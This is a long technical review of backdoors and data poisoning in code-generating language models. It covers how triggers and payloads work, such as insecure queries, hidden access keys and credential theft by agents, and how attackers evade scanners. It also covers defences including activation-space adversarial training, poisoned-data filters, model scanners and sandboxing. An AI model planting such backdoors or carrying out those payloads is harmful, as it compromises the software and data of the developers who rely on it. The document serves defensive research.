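The backdoor may remain after the count falls from 90 to 0, so the red team could be wrong to conclude that the repair worked. No training prompt contained the exact trigger, so the loss did not depend on how the model responds to it. Forgetting the insecure code altogether would have fitted the training prompts equally well, but raising the threshold is probably a smaller change to the weights. The training also removed the near misses, which were the red team's best clue that a backdoor existed.

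Red-team training should work much better if the prompts include the trigger. The red team is very unlikely to include a rare phrase by chance. If the trigger is a common import line, they will probably use it by accident, but someone still has to notice that the resulting code is insecure.

### Whether deliberately installed backdoors are a fair test

One objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that the researchers installed the backdoors themselves and could train until the model had learned the behaviour thoroughly. Someone who plants files in a corpus has no control over the training, so a backdoor planted this way may be weaker and easier to remove. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also points out that the study does not show that models become deceptive by themselves, or how common malicious models are.

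The objection is weak for downloaded models, because an attacker who publishes a model does control its training. For planted data, the evidence is mixed. In *AdvBDGen* (2024), researchers planted a backdoor by poisoning 4 per cent of the data used to train a model's behaviour towards users. The attack succeeded 49 per cent of the time at first, and 35 per cent after the model was trained on harmlessness examples for three passes. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, the success rate fell from 29 to 22 per cent. The company-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining also survived clean post-training, but the language switch that Souly and colleagues studied almost vanished after fine-tuning on examples that taught the opposite.

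Data poisoning can produce backdoors that resist safety training, though not every poisoned dataset does. Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors survived clean fine-tuning better, so a repair that fails on a thoroughly trained backdoor might work on one that a model learned from a few hundred files.

### Searching activations instead of prompts

Latent adversarial training avoids the search for a trigger because it alters activations instead of prompts. The basic version looks for any change that raises the loss on the correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted version, which looks for a change that produces a particular kind of bad answer. With h(x) again for the activations at one layer and g for the rest of the model, the search finds

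δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimises L(g(h(x) + δ), y_bad)

and training then adjusts the weights θ to make the good answer likely despite that change:

min over θ: average of L(g(h(x) + δ*), y_good)

Adversarial training on activations can work without knowing the trigger because a trigger affects the answer only by changing activations. Suppose that one activation is 0 for ordinary prompts, that the trigger raises it to 4, and that the model writes insecure code whenever it is above 3. A search through activations only has to raise this number above 3, whereas a search through prompts has to find the right phrase. The model can then learn to write secure code when the activation is above 3 too.

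The limit ε has to be large enough for the search to reach the insecure behaviour. In this example, a search with ε = 2 never does, so the training misses the backdoor, just as a red team without the trigger does. But a very large ε makes the search more likely to find activations that no prompt produces.

The developer also has to supply y_bad, an example of the bad behaviour. The basic version does not need one, but there are many ways to spoil an answer, most of them unrelated to the backdoor.

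### Results of latent adversarial training

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) tested the basic version of this approach. The researchers planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta, using 25 poisoned examples for each in a training set of about 20,000. Each trigger was a keyword, and each payload was a nonsensical piece of text. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 clean examples while making adversarial changes to the activations of one early layer. For comparison, they also tried random changes to the activations and adversarial changes to the input embeddings.

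In a repeat of the experiment with two sets of conversations, latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better than input-side adversarial training on one set and worse on the other, although the backdoors were the same. Each of the three methods made a backdoor stronger in some runs. Measuring the change requires the trigger, so a developer who doesn't know it could not tell whether training had weakened or strengthened the backdoor.

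Casper and colleagues also tested image classifiers, using a measure that combines accuracy on clean images with resistance to the trigger. Latent adversarial training improved on the input-side method by 68 per cent when the trigger was a patch pasted into the picture, but by only 1.5 per cent when it was a natural feature of some pictures. An import line in a program is more like a natural feature than a pasted patch, so the method might have a smaller advantage against import-line triggers in code, though the analogy is loose.

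Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models that other researchers had backdoored by corrupting the human feedback used in reinforcement learning. The models complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The team assumed that a developer knew roughly what the bad behaviour was, and used a general collection of harmful and harmless answers instead of outputs from the backdoor. They compared ordinary preference training with preference training under targeted changes to four layers, and the targeted version did better.

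A separate model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores for safer answers. The table shows the average scores for four of the five models when the trigger was present.

| Model | Before repair | Preference training | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| B | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| C | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| D | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

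Preference training alone did little to weaken the backdoor in model C and slightly strengthened it in the fifth model. Adding latent adversarial training made the backdoor much weaker in every case, and it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point compared with preference training alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues' results do not fully support their suggestion that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. Model C still scored 3.95 without the trigger and 0.00 with it, so the trigger continued to affect its answers. None of the five backdoors involved code, and all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The researchers also found that the results depended on the choice of data, layers and ε, which is a problem for a developer who has no trigger to test with.

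### BEEAR

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a related repair method, based on the finding that the trigger in each of several backdoored models shifted the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. The method therefore searches for one change to the activations that works on all prompts, instead of a separate change for each.

The search looks for a δ that makes the bad answer likely and the good answer unlikely:

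δ* = the δ that minimises the average of [L(F(x, δ), y_bad) − L(F(x, δ), y_good)]

where F(x, δ) is the model's output when δ is added to the activations. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

average of L(F(x, δ*), y_good) + average of L(F(x_p), y_p)

The first loss trains the model to give the good answer despite δ*. The second uses ordinary requests x_p with good answers y_p to keep the model useful. The two steps alternate until the model's score on a helpfulness test stops changing. In the experiments, the search changed the activations of the last five tokens at the ninth of 32 layers.

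Seven models had backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. Adversarial training with a single word of agreement as the bad answer cut the attack success rate from between 82 and 99 per cent to between 0 and 9 per cent. The developer needed only examples of how a model begins when it complies, not examples of what the attacker had taught the models to write.

Zeng and colleagues also compared BEEAR with adversarial training that searches for harmful tokens at the end of the prompt. The real trigger was 12 tokens long. The table shows the percentage of triggered requests on which the attack still worked. Before repair, it worked on about 90 per cent.

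| Repair | Trigger at the end | Trigger at the start | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for 3 tokens | 41.7 | 87.5 | 10–11 hours |
| Search for 12 tokens | 6.6 | 79.2 | 21–23 hours |
| BEEAR | 5.0 | 8.3 | 0.1 hours |

Searching for tokens worked well only when the developer correctly guessed the trigger's length and position. BEEAR required neither guess, because a trigger at the start of a prompt still affects the activations of the last tokens.

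### The test on insecure code

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on one code backdoor. They rebuilt the year-triggered backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* in the open model Mistral-7B by fine-tuning it on a mix of Hubinger's poisoned data and ordinary instructions. They then had the model complete 17 programming tasks and checked the results with the scanner CodeQL. Before BEEAR was applied, 8 of the 17 programs were insecure with the trigger and 1 without it. Afterward, none were insecure with or without the trigger.

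The drop from 8 to 0 is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 17 tasks, the true rate after repair could be as high as about 20 per cent. The researchers did not check whether the programs worked. They measured usefulness with a general conversation test, on which the model's score barely changed, so they could have missed a loss of programming ability.

The main weakness of the test is that Zeng and colleagues took 1,000 of the bad examples from a part of the attacker's own dataset that they had held back from training. A real developer would not have this data. The test therefore shows that BEEAR can remove a code backdoor when the developer knows very well what the payload looks like, even without knowing the trigger.

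Developers could make their own examples by pairing secure and insecure answers for each weakness in a public catalogue. This would probably cover common flaws such as SQL injection, but it might miss a flaw that an attacker has disguised or invented. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may work less well when the developer's idea of bad behaviour differs from the attacker's. Their example is an attacker who wants the model to produce particular web addresses while the developer is training against harmful requests in general.

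This limitation could be more serious for coding agents. A backdoored agent's payload may be a command that is normal in one project and harmful in another, such as installing a package or uploading a file. To train against it, the developer needs examples that specify which packages or destinations are bad, but the attacker keeps those details secret.

### Backdoors that evade the search

Attackers can also design a backdoor to resist this kind of repair. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the EmbedX attack significantly weakened BEEAR's ability to remove the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues had expected that an attack might succeed if its trigger moved the activations less uniformly.

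A backdoor may be hard to find even if nobody designed it to evade repair. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model with a harmless backdoor, acquired in pretraining, that switches the output from English to French when it sees a Latin phrase. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal was separate from the activations the model normally uses to represent languages. The signal affected the choice of French words only at the end of the network.

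Latent adversarial training could have trouble removing such a backdoor. The search stops when it finds any change that produces the bad output, and it may find the mechanism the model normally uses to write French. Training would then suppress that mechanism and leave the one the trigger uses intact. The same could happen with insecure code, since a model has usually learned to write it from ordinary faulty programs as well as from the poisoned data. This is a conjecture, but it would help explain why a repair can succeed on one model and fail on another.

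### Recent comparisons on code and agents

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found this kind of variation with repair methods other than BEEAR, which they did not rerun. They trained two 4-billion-parameter models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, to insert a secret access key into code when a trigger was present. They then tried three repairs that need no trigger: ordinary clean fine-tuning, fine-tuning that also encouraged neighbouring layers to have similar activations, and a search for suspicious weights that compared clean and backdoored versions of the model.

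They also tried two repairs that use the trigger. One fine-tunes the model on ordinary requests that contain the trigger and have normal answers. The other, their own method NEEDLE, edits the weights without further training. The table shows attack success rates in per cent after repair.

| Model and trigger | Best of three repairs without the trigger | Fine-tuning with the trigger | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|
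| Gemma, trigger 1 | 2.5 | 84.0 | 0 |
| Gemma, trigger 2 | 0 | 91.5 | 0 |
| Qwen, trigger 1 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 0 |
| Qwen, trigger 2 | 33.0 | 90.0 | 0 |

A repair without the trigger could remove almost all of a backdoor from Gemma and still leave most of one in Qwen. The results in the first column are also better than a developer without the trigger could expect, because Kim and colleagues knew the trigger and could see which repair had worked best. The developer would have to choose a repair without knowing that.

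Fine-tuning with the trigger did surprisingly badly, probably because the training requests came from a general set of instructions, while the backdoor appeared only in programming tasks. The model could learn to ignore the trigger in general requests and keep responding to it in code. Repairing a code model may therefore require training on programming tasks that contain the trigger.

NEEDLE compares average activations with and without the trigger to find a direction b of length 1 that represents the backdoor. In its simplest form, it changes each weight matrix W that adds to the model's activations to

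W′ = W − b·bᵀW

so that bᵀW′ = 0, and the layer can no longer add anything in that direction. In one test on a different backdoor, this simple edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, because the direction overlapped with those that the model uses to refuse requests. The full method protects the refusal directions and kept the increase to about 6 points. It is a good option once somebody has found the trigger, but it cannot find one.

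Other researchers remove unknown backdoors by first adding known ones. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports average attack success rates between 2.9 and 5.9 per cent on three models after this kind of repair. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the developer first trains the agent to give a harmless response to a trigger the developer has chosen. Across 115 experiments, this training erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. Training the agent to forget the harmless backdoor then removed almost all the remaining ones.

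The original backdoor never survived when both triggers were of the same type. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger cannot deliberately match its type, but could install several harmless backdoors with different types of trigger.

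## Other defences: filtering, scanning, tracing and limits on use

Adversarial training leaves poisoned files in the training set and tries to make the model resist them. A developer can also remove the files before training, weaken their effect during training, test the finished model, trace a bad suggestion back to the files that caused it, or limit the damage a bad suggestion can do.

### Checking code before training

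Scanners (static analysers) such as Semgrep and CodeQL apply the same rules to accidental and planted flaws, so they are well suited to finding faulty code. When Improta and colleagues removed every function that Semgrep flagged from the training data, their model wrote about 63 per cent fewer detectable faults.

Planted flaws are harder to find because an attacker can test the files against the same analysers that defenders use before publishing them. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, ran CodeQL on files from eight attacks that plant a flaw in web page rendering. CodeQL missed 53 per cent of the files that left the insecure code visible, all the files that hid it in documentation, and 83 to 100 per cent of the files disguised with CodeBreaker's methods.

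A developer can also ask a language model to review the files. In the same test, this kind of review missed between 62 and 89 per cent, but newer models seem much better at recognising disguised code. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) made 150 insecure samples with CodeBreaker's method for evading GPT-4. They then named the flaw and asked each model whether the code contained it. GPT-4 recognised 23 per cent of the samples and GPT-5 mini 98 per cent. Every sample was insecure, so the test does not show how often these models would flag sound code.

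### Duplicates and trusted sources

Deduplication removes files that are nearly the same as others. A common method splits each file into short overlapping runs of tokens and measures how many runs two files share:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two files have 100 different runs each and share 90, then J is 90/110, or 0.82. With a limit of 0.8, the developer would keep only one of the two. Removing near-copies reduces the effect of both poison that repeats the same file with small changes and mistakes that thousands of programmers have copied. It does little against varied poison such as Poison Fountain's output.

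Developers can also train only on code from repositories they trust. Popularity is weak evidence that a repository is trustworthy, because attackers can inflate it. Gao and colleagues took their test files from repositories with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), yet they assume an attacker who inflates star counts. Accepting code only from maintainers with a long public record is stricter, but it leaves much less code to train on, and trusted programmers still make mistakes.

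### Outliers in a model's activations

Other filters train a model on the suspect data and look for samples that it represents in an unusual way. Spectral signatures starts from the activations hᵢ that the model computes for each sample. It subtracts their average μ, finds the direction v along which the samples differ most, and gives each sample the score

sᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²

The developer removes the samples with the highest scores. This works if the trigger causes the largest differences between samples. Activation clustering instead splits each label's samples into two groups by their activations. If one group is unusually small, the developer treats its samples as poisoned.

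In one of Geiping's tests, both filters stopped an attack on images with almost no side effects. They did much worse on code in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared them with the paper's own filter, KillBadCode. The researchers poisoned 1 per cent of the training samples for four tasks, using five kinds of trigger for each. The table gives the average percentage of poisoned samples that each filter caught, followed by the percentage of clean samples that it wrongly flagged.

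| Task | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | 26.1 / 13.2 | 27.2 / 26.2 | 100 / 10.1 |
| Finding duplicated code | 1.0 / 3.1 | 22.8 / 34.1 | 100 / 9.1 |
| Code search | 7.4 / 8.9 | 16.8 / 26.8 | 100 / 6.1 |
| Code repair | 1.1 / 3.2 | 55.0 / 31.1 | 100 / 2.2 |

In most cases the two older filters flagged poisoned samples about as often as clean ones, or less often. This is probably because programs differ in many ways unrelated to a trigger, so the largest difference between samples rarely comes from the trigger.

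### Code that looks unnatural

KillBadCode relies on the fact that programmers write repetitive code, so a trigger that an attacker inserts tends to look out of place. It uses a very simple language model that predicts each token from the three before it. The developer trains this model on about 2,000 clean pieces of code, then filters the suspect data in four steps:

1. Measure how surprising each piece of code is to the simple model, using the average loss per token.
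2. Delete one token at a time and note how much the loss falls.
3. Add up the falls for each distinct token over the whole dataset.
4. Treat the 10 tokens with the highest totals as triggers, and remove every sample that contains one.

The third step reduces false alarms. In a hypothetical example, deleting an ordinary but rare name lowers the loss by 0.5 in one file and has no effect elsewhere, while deleting the trigger lowers it by only 0.05 but in 200 files. The totals across files are 0.5 and 10, so the trigger stands out despite its smaller effect in each file.

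The filter works worse with a larger language model. On one poisoned dataset, the simple model and Code Llama both caught every poisoned sample, but the simple model flagged 3.8 per cent of the clean samples and took 20 minutes, while Code Llama flagged 92.9 per cent and took over 21 hours. Sun and colleagues explain that a large model uses the whole file as context, so one odd token hardly affects its predictions.

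The paper reports an average false-alarm rate of 8.3 per cent for KillBadCode, but the 20 rates in its main results average nearly 7 per cent. The highest, 23.4 per cent, was for an attack that renames variables. The perfect detection rate is also hard to reconcile with one result for code repair. After filtering, an attack that mixed several triggers still worked on 15 per cent of triggered inputs, while a model trained on clean data never produced the payload.

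KillBadCode cannot find triggers in comments, which many of the attacks on code completion use. It would probably also miss a common import line, because it looks natural. The researchers tried a very common word as a trigger, but the attack worked poorly because 61 per cent of the samples already contained the word. A natural but less common trigger could better balance evading the filter with making the attack effective. When the researchers chose more natural triggers to evade the filter, it still caught about 95 per cent of the poisoned samples.

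### Why most alarms are false

A filter with a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate can still be wrong about nearly every file it flags, because poisoned files are so rare. In a corpus of one million files, 250 of them poisoned, a detector that catches 97 per cent of the poisoned files and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean ones would flag about 240 poisoned files and 10,000 clean ones.

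| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned files | about 243 | about 7 |
| Clean files | about 10,000 | about 989,750 |

Only 2.4 per cent of the flagged files are poisoned. In general, if the poisoned share of the corpus is ρ, the detection rate r and the false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are right is

r · ρ / (r · ρ + f · (1 − ρ))

For half of the alarms to be right in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.024 per cent. Sun and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the samples KillBadCode flagged for one attack were poisoned, which fits a test with equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned and a false-alarm rate of 3.8 per cent, the same formula gives a share of 21 per cent.

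How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged files. Deleting them all removes only 1 per cent of the corpus and leaves about seven poisoned files, whereas the attack by Souly and colleagues failed even with 100 poisoned documents. Reviewing the flagged files by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 340 hours. If the developer accused the people who wrote them, about 98 in 100 accusations would be mistaken.

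Deleting flagged files can do unnoticed harm if the false alarms fall mainly on one kind of code. A detector that reacts to encryption functions, for example, could remove much of the good encryption code along with the bad. An attacker who knows the detection rate can also plant more files. They would need to plant about 8,300 for 250 to get past a filter that catches 97 per cent.

### A loss function that limits surprises

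If some poison remains, the developer can change how strongly the model learns from it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, observed that models learn the general patterns in their data before they pick up a backdoor later in fine-tuning. They attribute the backdoor learning to the ordinary loss, −log p, which grows without limit as p, the probability the model assigns to the token in the training file, approaches zero.

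Their loss function, DeCE, mixes p with the right answer. Leaving out a small adjustment to the labels, the loss for one token becomes

L = −log(a · p + 1 − a), with a = αᵉ

where e is the number of the current pass through the data and α is slightly below 1. The loss can never exceed −log(1 − a), and this limit falls with every pass. If α is 0.9, then a is 0.59 on the fifth pass and the limit is about 0.89. The ordinary loss for a token with a probability of 0.001 is 6.9.

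Training pushes up the model's raw score for the token with a strength of 1 − p under the ordinary loss and a · p · (1 − p) / (a · p + 1 − a) under DeCE. On the fifth pass, a token with p = 0.5 gets a push of 0.5 from the ordinary loss and 0.21 from DeCE. For a token with p = 0.001, the figures are almost 1 and 0.0014. With DeCE, the model therefore keeps learning from lines to which it already gives a moderate probability, but learns very little from lines to which it gives a very low one, such as an insecure query after an unfamiliar tag.

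Yang and colleagues tested DeCE on five models with 125 to 350 million parameters. The payloads were an infinite loop and a database query that lets an attacker in without a valid password. Against four kinds of trigger, DeCE cut the attack success rate to 0.05 per cent or less, from over 90 per cent in many cases. On two measures of how similar the models' ordinary answers were to reference answers, scores fell by at most about 3 and 6 points out of 100 respectively, and both sometimes rose. Another loss function with an upper limit worked in many of the same tests but left one attack with a 96 per cent success rate.

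DeCE has an advantage over most other defences because the developer does not need to know the trigger or the payload. But it treats everything surprising alike, so it might also slow the learning of rare but correct techniques. It probably does nothing about common faulty code, because the model soon learns to predict that code. The schedule also relies on several passes through the data, as in fine-tuning, and it is unclear how it would work in pretraining, where a model may train on most files only once.

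### Scanning a finished model

People who download a model or use one over the internet usually cannot inspect its training data. Yan and colleagues, whose lead author also led the CodeBreaker study, built a scanner called CodeScan that only has to send prompts to the model and read its answers. It exploits a weakness of poisoned models: once the first token of the payload is in place, the model tends to write the rest even without the trigger. The scan works as follows:

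1. The user names a kind of flaw and supplies 20 ordinary prompts in which it could occur.
2. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of every prompt and collects the 20 continuations.
3. It replaces names and values with placeholders and groups the continuations by structure.
4. If one or two structures dominate, GPT-5 mini checks them for the flaw. If it finds the flaw, CodeScan flags the model. Otherwise the scan moves on to the next token.

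To decide whether a structure dominates, CodeScan compares the sizes of the groups. If the 20 continuations fall into groups of 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1, it keeps the largest, which has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next. Otherwise it calculates the entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of continuations in group i. Five groups of four give the highest possible entropy for five groups, so CodeScan drops that token.

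Placeholders are necessary because a poisoned model may write the same flaw with different file names each time. Harmless code can be just as repetitive, so the check for a flaw is also necessary. For example, a clean model may list the months of the year after the word "month", whatever the prompt.

The researchers tested CodeScan on 111 models with about 7 billion parameters, 84 of them poisoned, and on six larger models. It flagged all 84 poisoned models and recovered the planted flaw correctly in 81, taking just under an hour on average. It also flagged two of the 27 clean models (7.4 per cent), but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 24 per cent. BAIT, an earlier scanner designed for general language models, flagged 70 per cent of the clean models.

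CodeScan's main limitation is that the user has to name the flaw. A scan for disabled certificate checks will not find a backdoor that weakens encryption. Attackers can also use several versions of a flaw. In a test with three differently written versions and one trigger, CodeScan found two and missed the third, although the model offered that version as its top suggestion for only one of 20 prompts. Lowering the poison rate did not help the attacker, because CodeScan could recover the flaw even when the attack rarely worked.

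Ordinary faulty code may also cause a positive result, but this hardly matters to someone choosing a model, because the model writes insecure code either way.

### Training a model to write secure code

Developers can also fine-tune a finished model on secure programming. Two methods, SVEN (2023) and SafeCoder (2024), train on pairs of programs from before and after a security fix and focus on the lines that changed. SVEN keeps the model's weights unchanged and learns a short series of numbers that is placed before the prompt to steer the model towards secure code. SafeCoder changes the weights and mixes the security examples with ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

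SafeCoder raises the probability of the repaired lines and lowers the probability of the vulnerable ones. For each vulnerable token with probability p, it adds the penalty −log(1 − p) to the loss. The penalty is about 2.3 when the model gives the token a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.1.

Both methods target faulty code, and they should also help against targeted poisoning without a trigger, because the secure examples contradict what the model learned. A backdoor is harder to remove, because it may survive this training as it can survive other clean fine-tuning. The pairs also cover only flaws that somebody has already found and fixed.

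### Tracing a bad suggestion to its source

Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer to find the training files that caused a model to write insecure code. It needs the fine-tuning data and one report of a bad suggestion, including the prompt that led to it.

A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, first describes the unsafe behaviour in a structured summary and picks out the insecure code c. CodeTracer then splits each training file d into functions dᵢ, turns them into lists of numbers e(dᵢ), and scores the file by its most similar function:

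score(c, d) = maxᵢ cos(e(c), e(dᵢ))

Taking the maximum prevents an attacker from hiding an insecure function in a long file of harmless ones. Finally, GPT-4.1 compares the 500 highest-scoring files with the summary and decides which contain the same unsafe behaviour.

CodeTracer missed at most 3 per cent of the planted files in tests with eight attacks and three kinds of flaw. It took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents per report. After the researchers removed the files it had identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time. When attackers padded the insecure functions with irrelevant code, CodeTracer missed 5 per cent of the planted files. Adding comments that instructed the reviewing model to ignore the code had less effect.

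The main tests of CodeTracer used 80,000 clean files and 20 planted ones, or 140 planted ones for TrojanPuzzle. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* reports that the poisoned files went into a pool of more than a million. The researchers collected about 1.08 million files but did not use them all in the main tests. In a separate test with 8 million clean files and one kind of flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 2 per cent.

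The base-rate problem is smaller for CodeTracer but remains. In the tests with 20 planted files, it also flagged between 25 and 72 clean ones, so 56 to 78 per cent of the flagged files were clean. One person can still read a list that short. The number of clean files flagged stays low because the search starts from a known flaw and passes only 500 files to the last step. Help Net Security adds that a low false-alarm rate means little unless the clean files include code that resembles the poison.

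The tool also works only if somebody notices the bad suggestion and the developer still has the training data. Somebody who only downloaded the model cannot use it. An attacker could submit a false report to get another person's files removed, so the researchers suggest that a human check reports first. Removing the files does not repair the existing model, which the developer has to retrain or replace.

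### Limits on what the output can do

Limits on use work without anyone knowing whether a model is poisoned. They also reduce the harm from faulty code and prompt injection.

Reviewing the code a model writes has an advantage over testing the model, because the reviewer can see an insecure line in the finished program without knowing the trigger. But reviewers have to look carefully, and in the CodeBreaker user study nine of ten programmers accepted a planted flaw. An automatic reviewer can help, preferably a model from another developer, since a model with the same origins might have the same backdoor.

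Ordinary tests should catch much of the faulty code that untargeted poisoning would produce, but finding a security flaw usually takes a test that attacks the program. For example, a test of a web form could enter a database command in the name field and check that the program treats it as text.

A coding agent needs tighter limits because its commands take effect before anyone reviews them. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent can reach only certain files and network addresses. The backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues trained tried to download a script from the attacker's server. This download would fail in a sandbox that allows connections only to approved addresses. The agents that Zhan and colleagues studied tried to send out a file of credentials. Minimal permissions would prevent this by giving the agent no access to that file, or access only to a temporary password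 with few rights.

A sandbox doesn't stop the agent from writing insecure code that people later use outside the sandbox. It also has to allow some actions, such as installing packages, and an attacker can exploit these.

Developers can require confirmation for the remaining risky commands, such as deleting files, installing software or sending data. Harmful requests are rare here too, and if only one in 1,000 is harmful, users may get used to clicking "yes" without reading. Asking only about a few serious actions should work better, though a well-chosen payload may still look normal, like the download command that Hu's agents issued while setting up software.

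### The defences compared

The table compares the defences' requirements and weaknesses. The weaknesses come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | What one must know or have in advance | Corruption it addresses | Measured weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Rules for each flaw | Faulty code and undisguised poison | CodeQL missed 47–100% of planted files |
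| Deduplication | A limit for similarity | Repeated copies of faulty or poisoned files | 98% of Poison Fountain samples were unique |
| Trusted sources | Whom to trust | Untargeted poison and backdoors from outsiders | Not measured |
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | A model trained on the suspect data | Backdoors | Caught on average 1–26% and 17–55% of poisoned samples, depending on the task |
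| KillBadCode | About 2,000 clean samples | Backdoors with unusual triggers in code | Wrongly flagged up to 23.4% of clean samples |
| DeCE | Control over training | Backdoors | Similarity to reference answers fell by up to about 3 points on one measure and 6 on another |
| CodeScan | The kind of flaw, with suitable prompts | Backdoors and targeted poisoning | Flagged 2 of 27 clean models and missed one of three versions of a flaw |
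| SVEN and SafeCoder | Pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs | Faulty code and targeted poisoning | Not measured on backdoors |
| CodeTracer | A bad suggestion and the training data | Backdoors that have already caused harm | With 20 planted files, 56–78% of flagged files were clean |
| Adversarial training | The attacker's kind of alteration, and correct outputs | Untargeted poison with correct labels, and some backdoors | Raised one image backdoor's success from 64.1% to 99.9% |
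| Review, tests and limits on agents | Which flaws and actions are dangerous | Faulty code, untargeted poison and backdoors | 9 of 10 programmers accepted a planted flaw |
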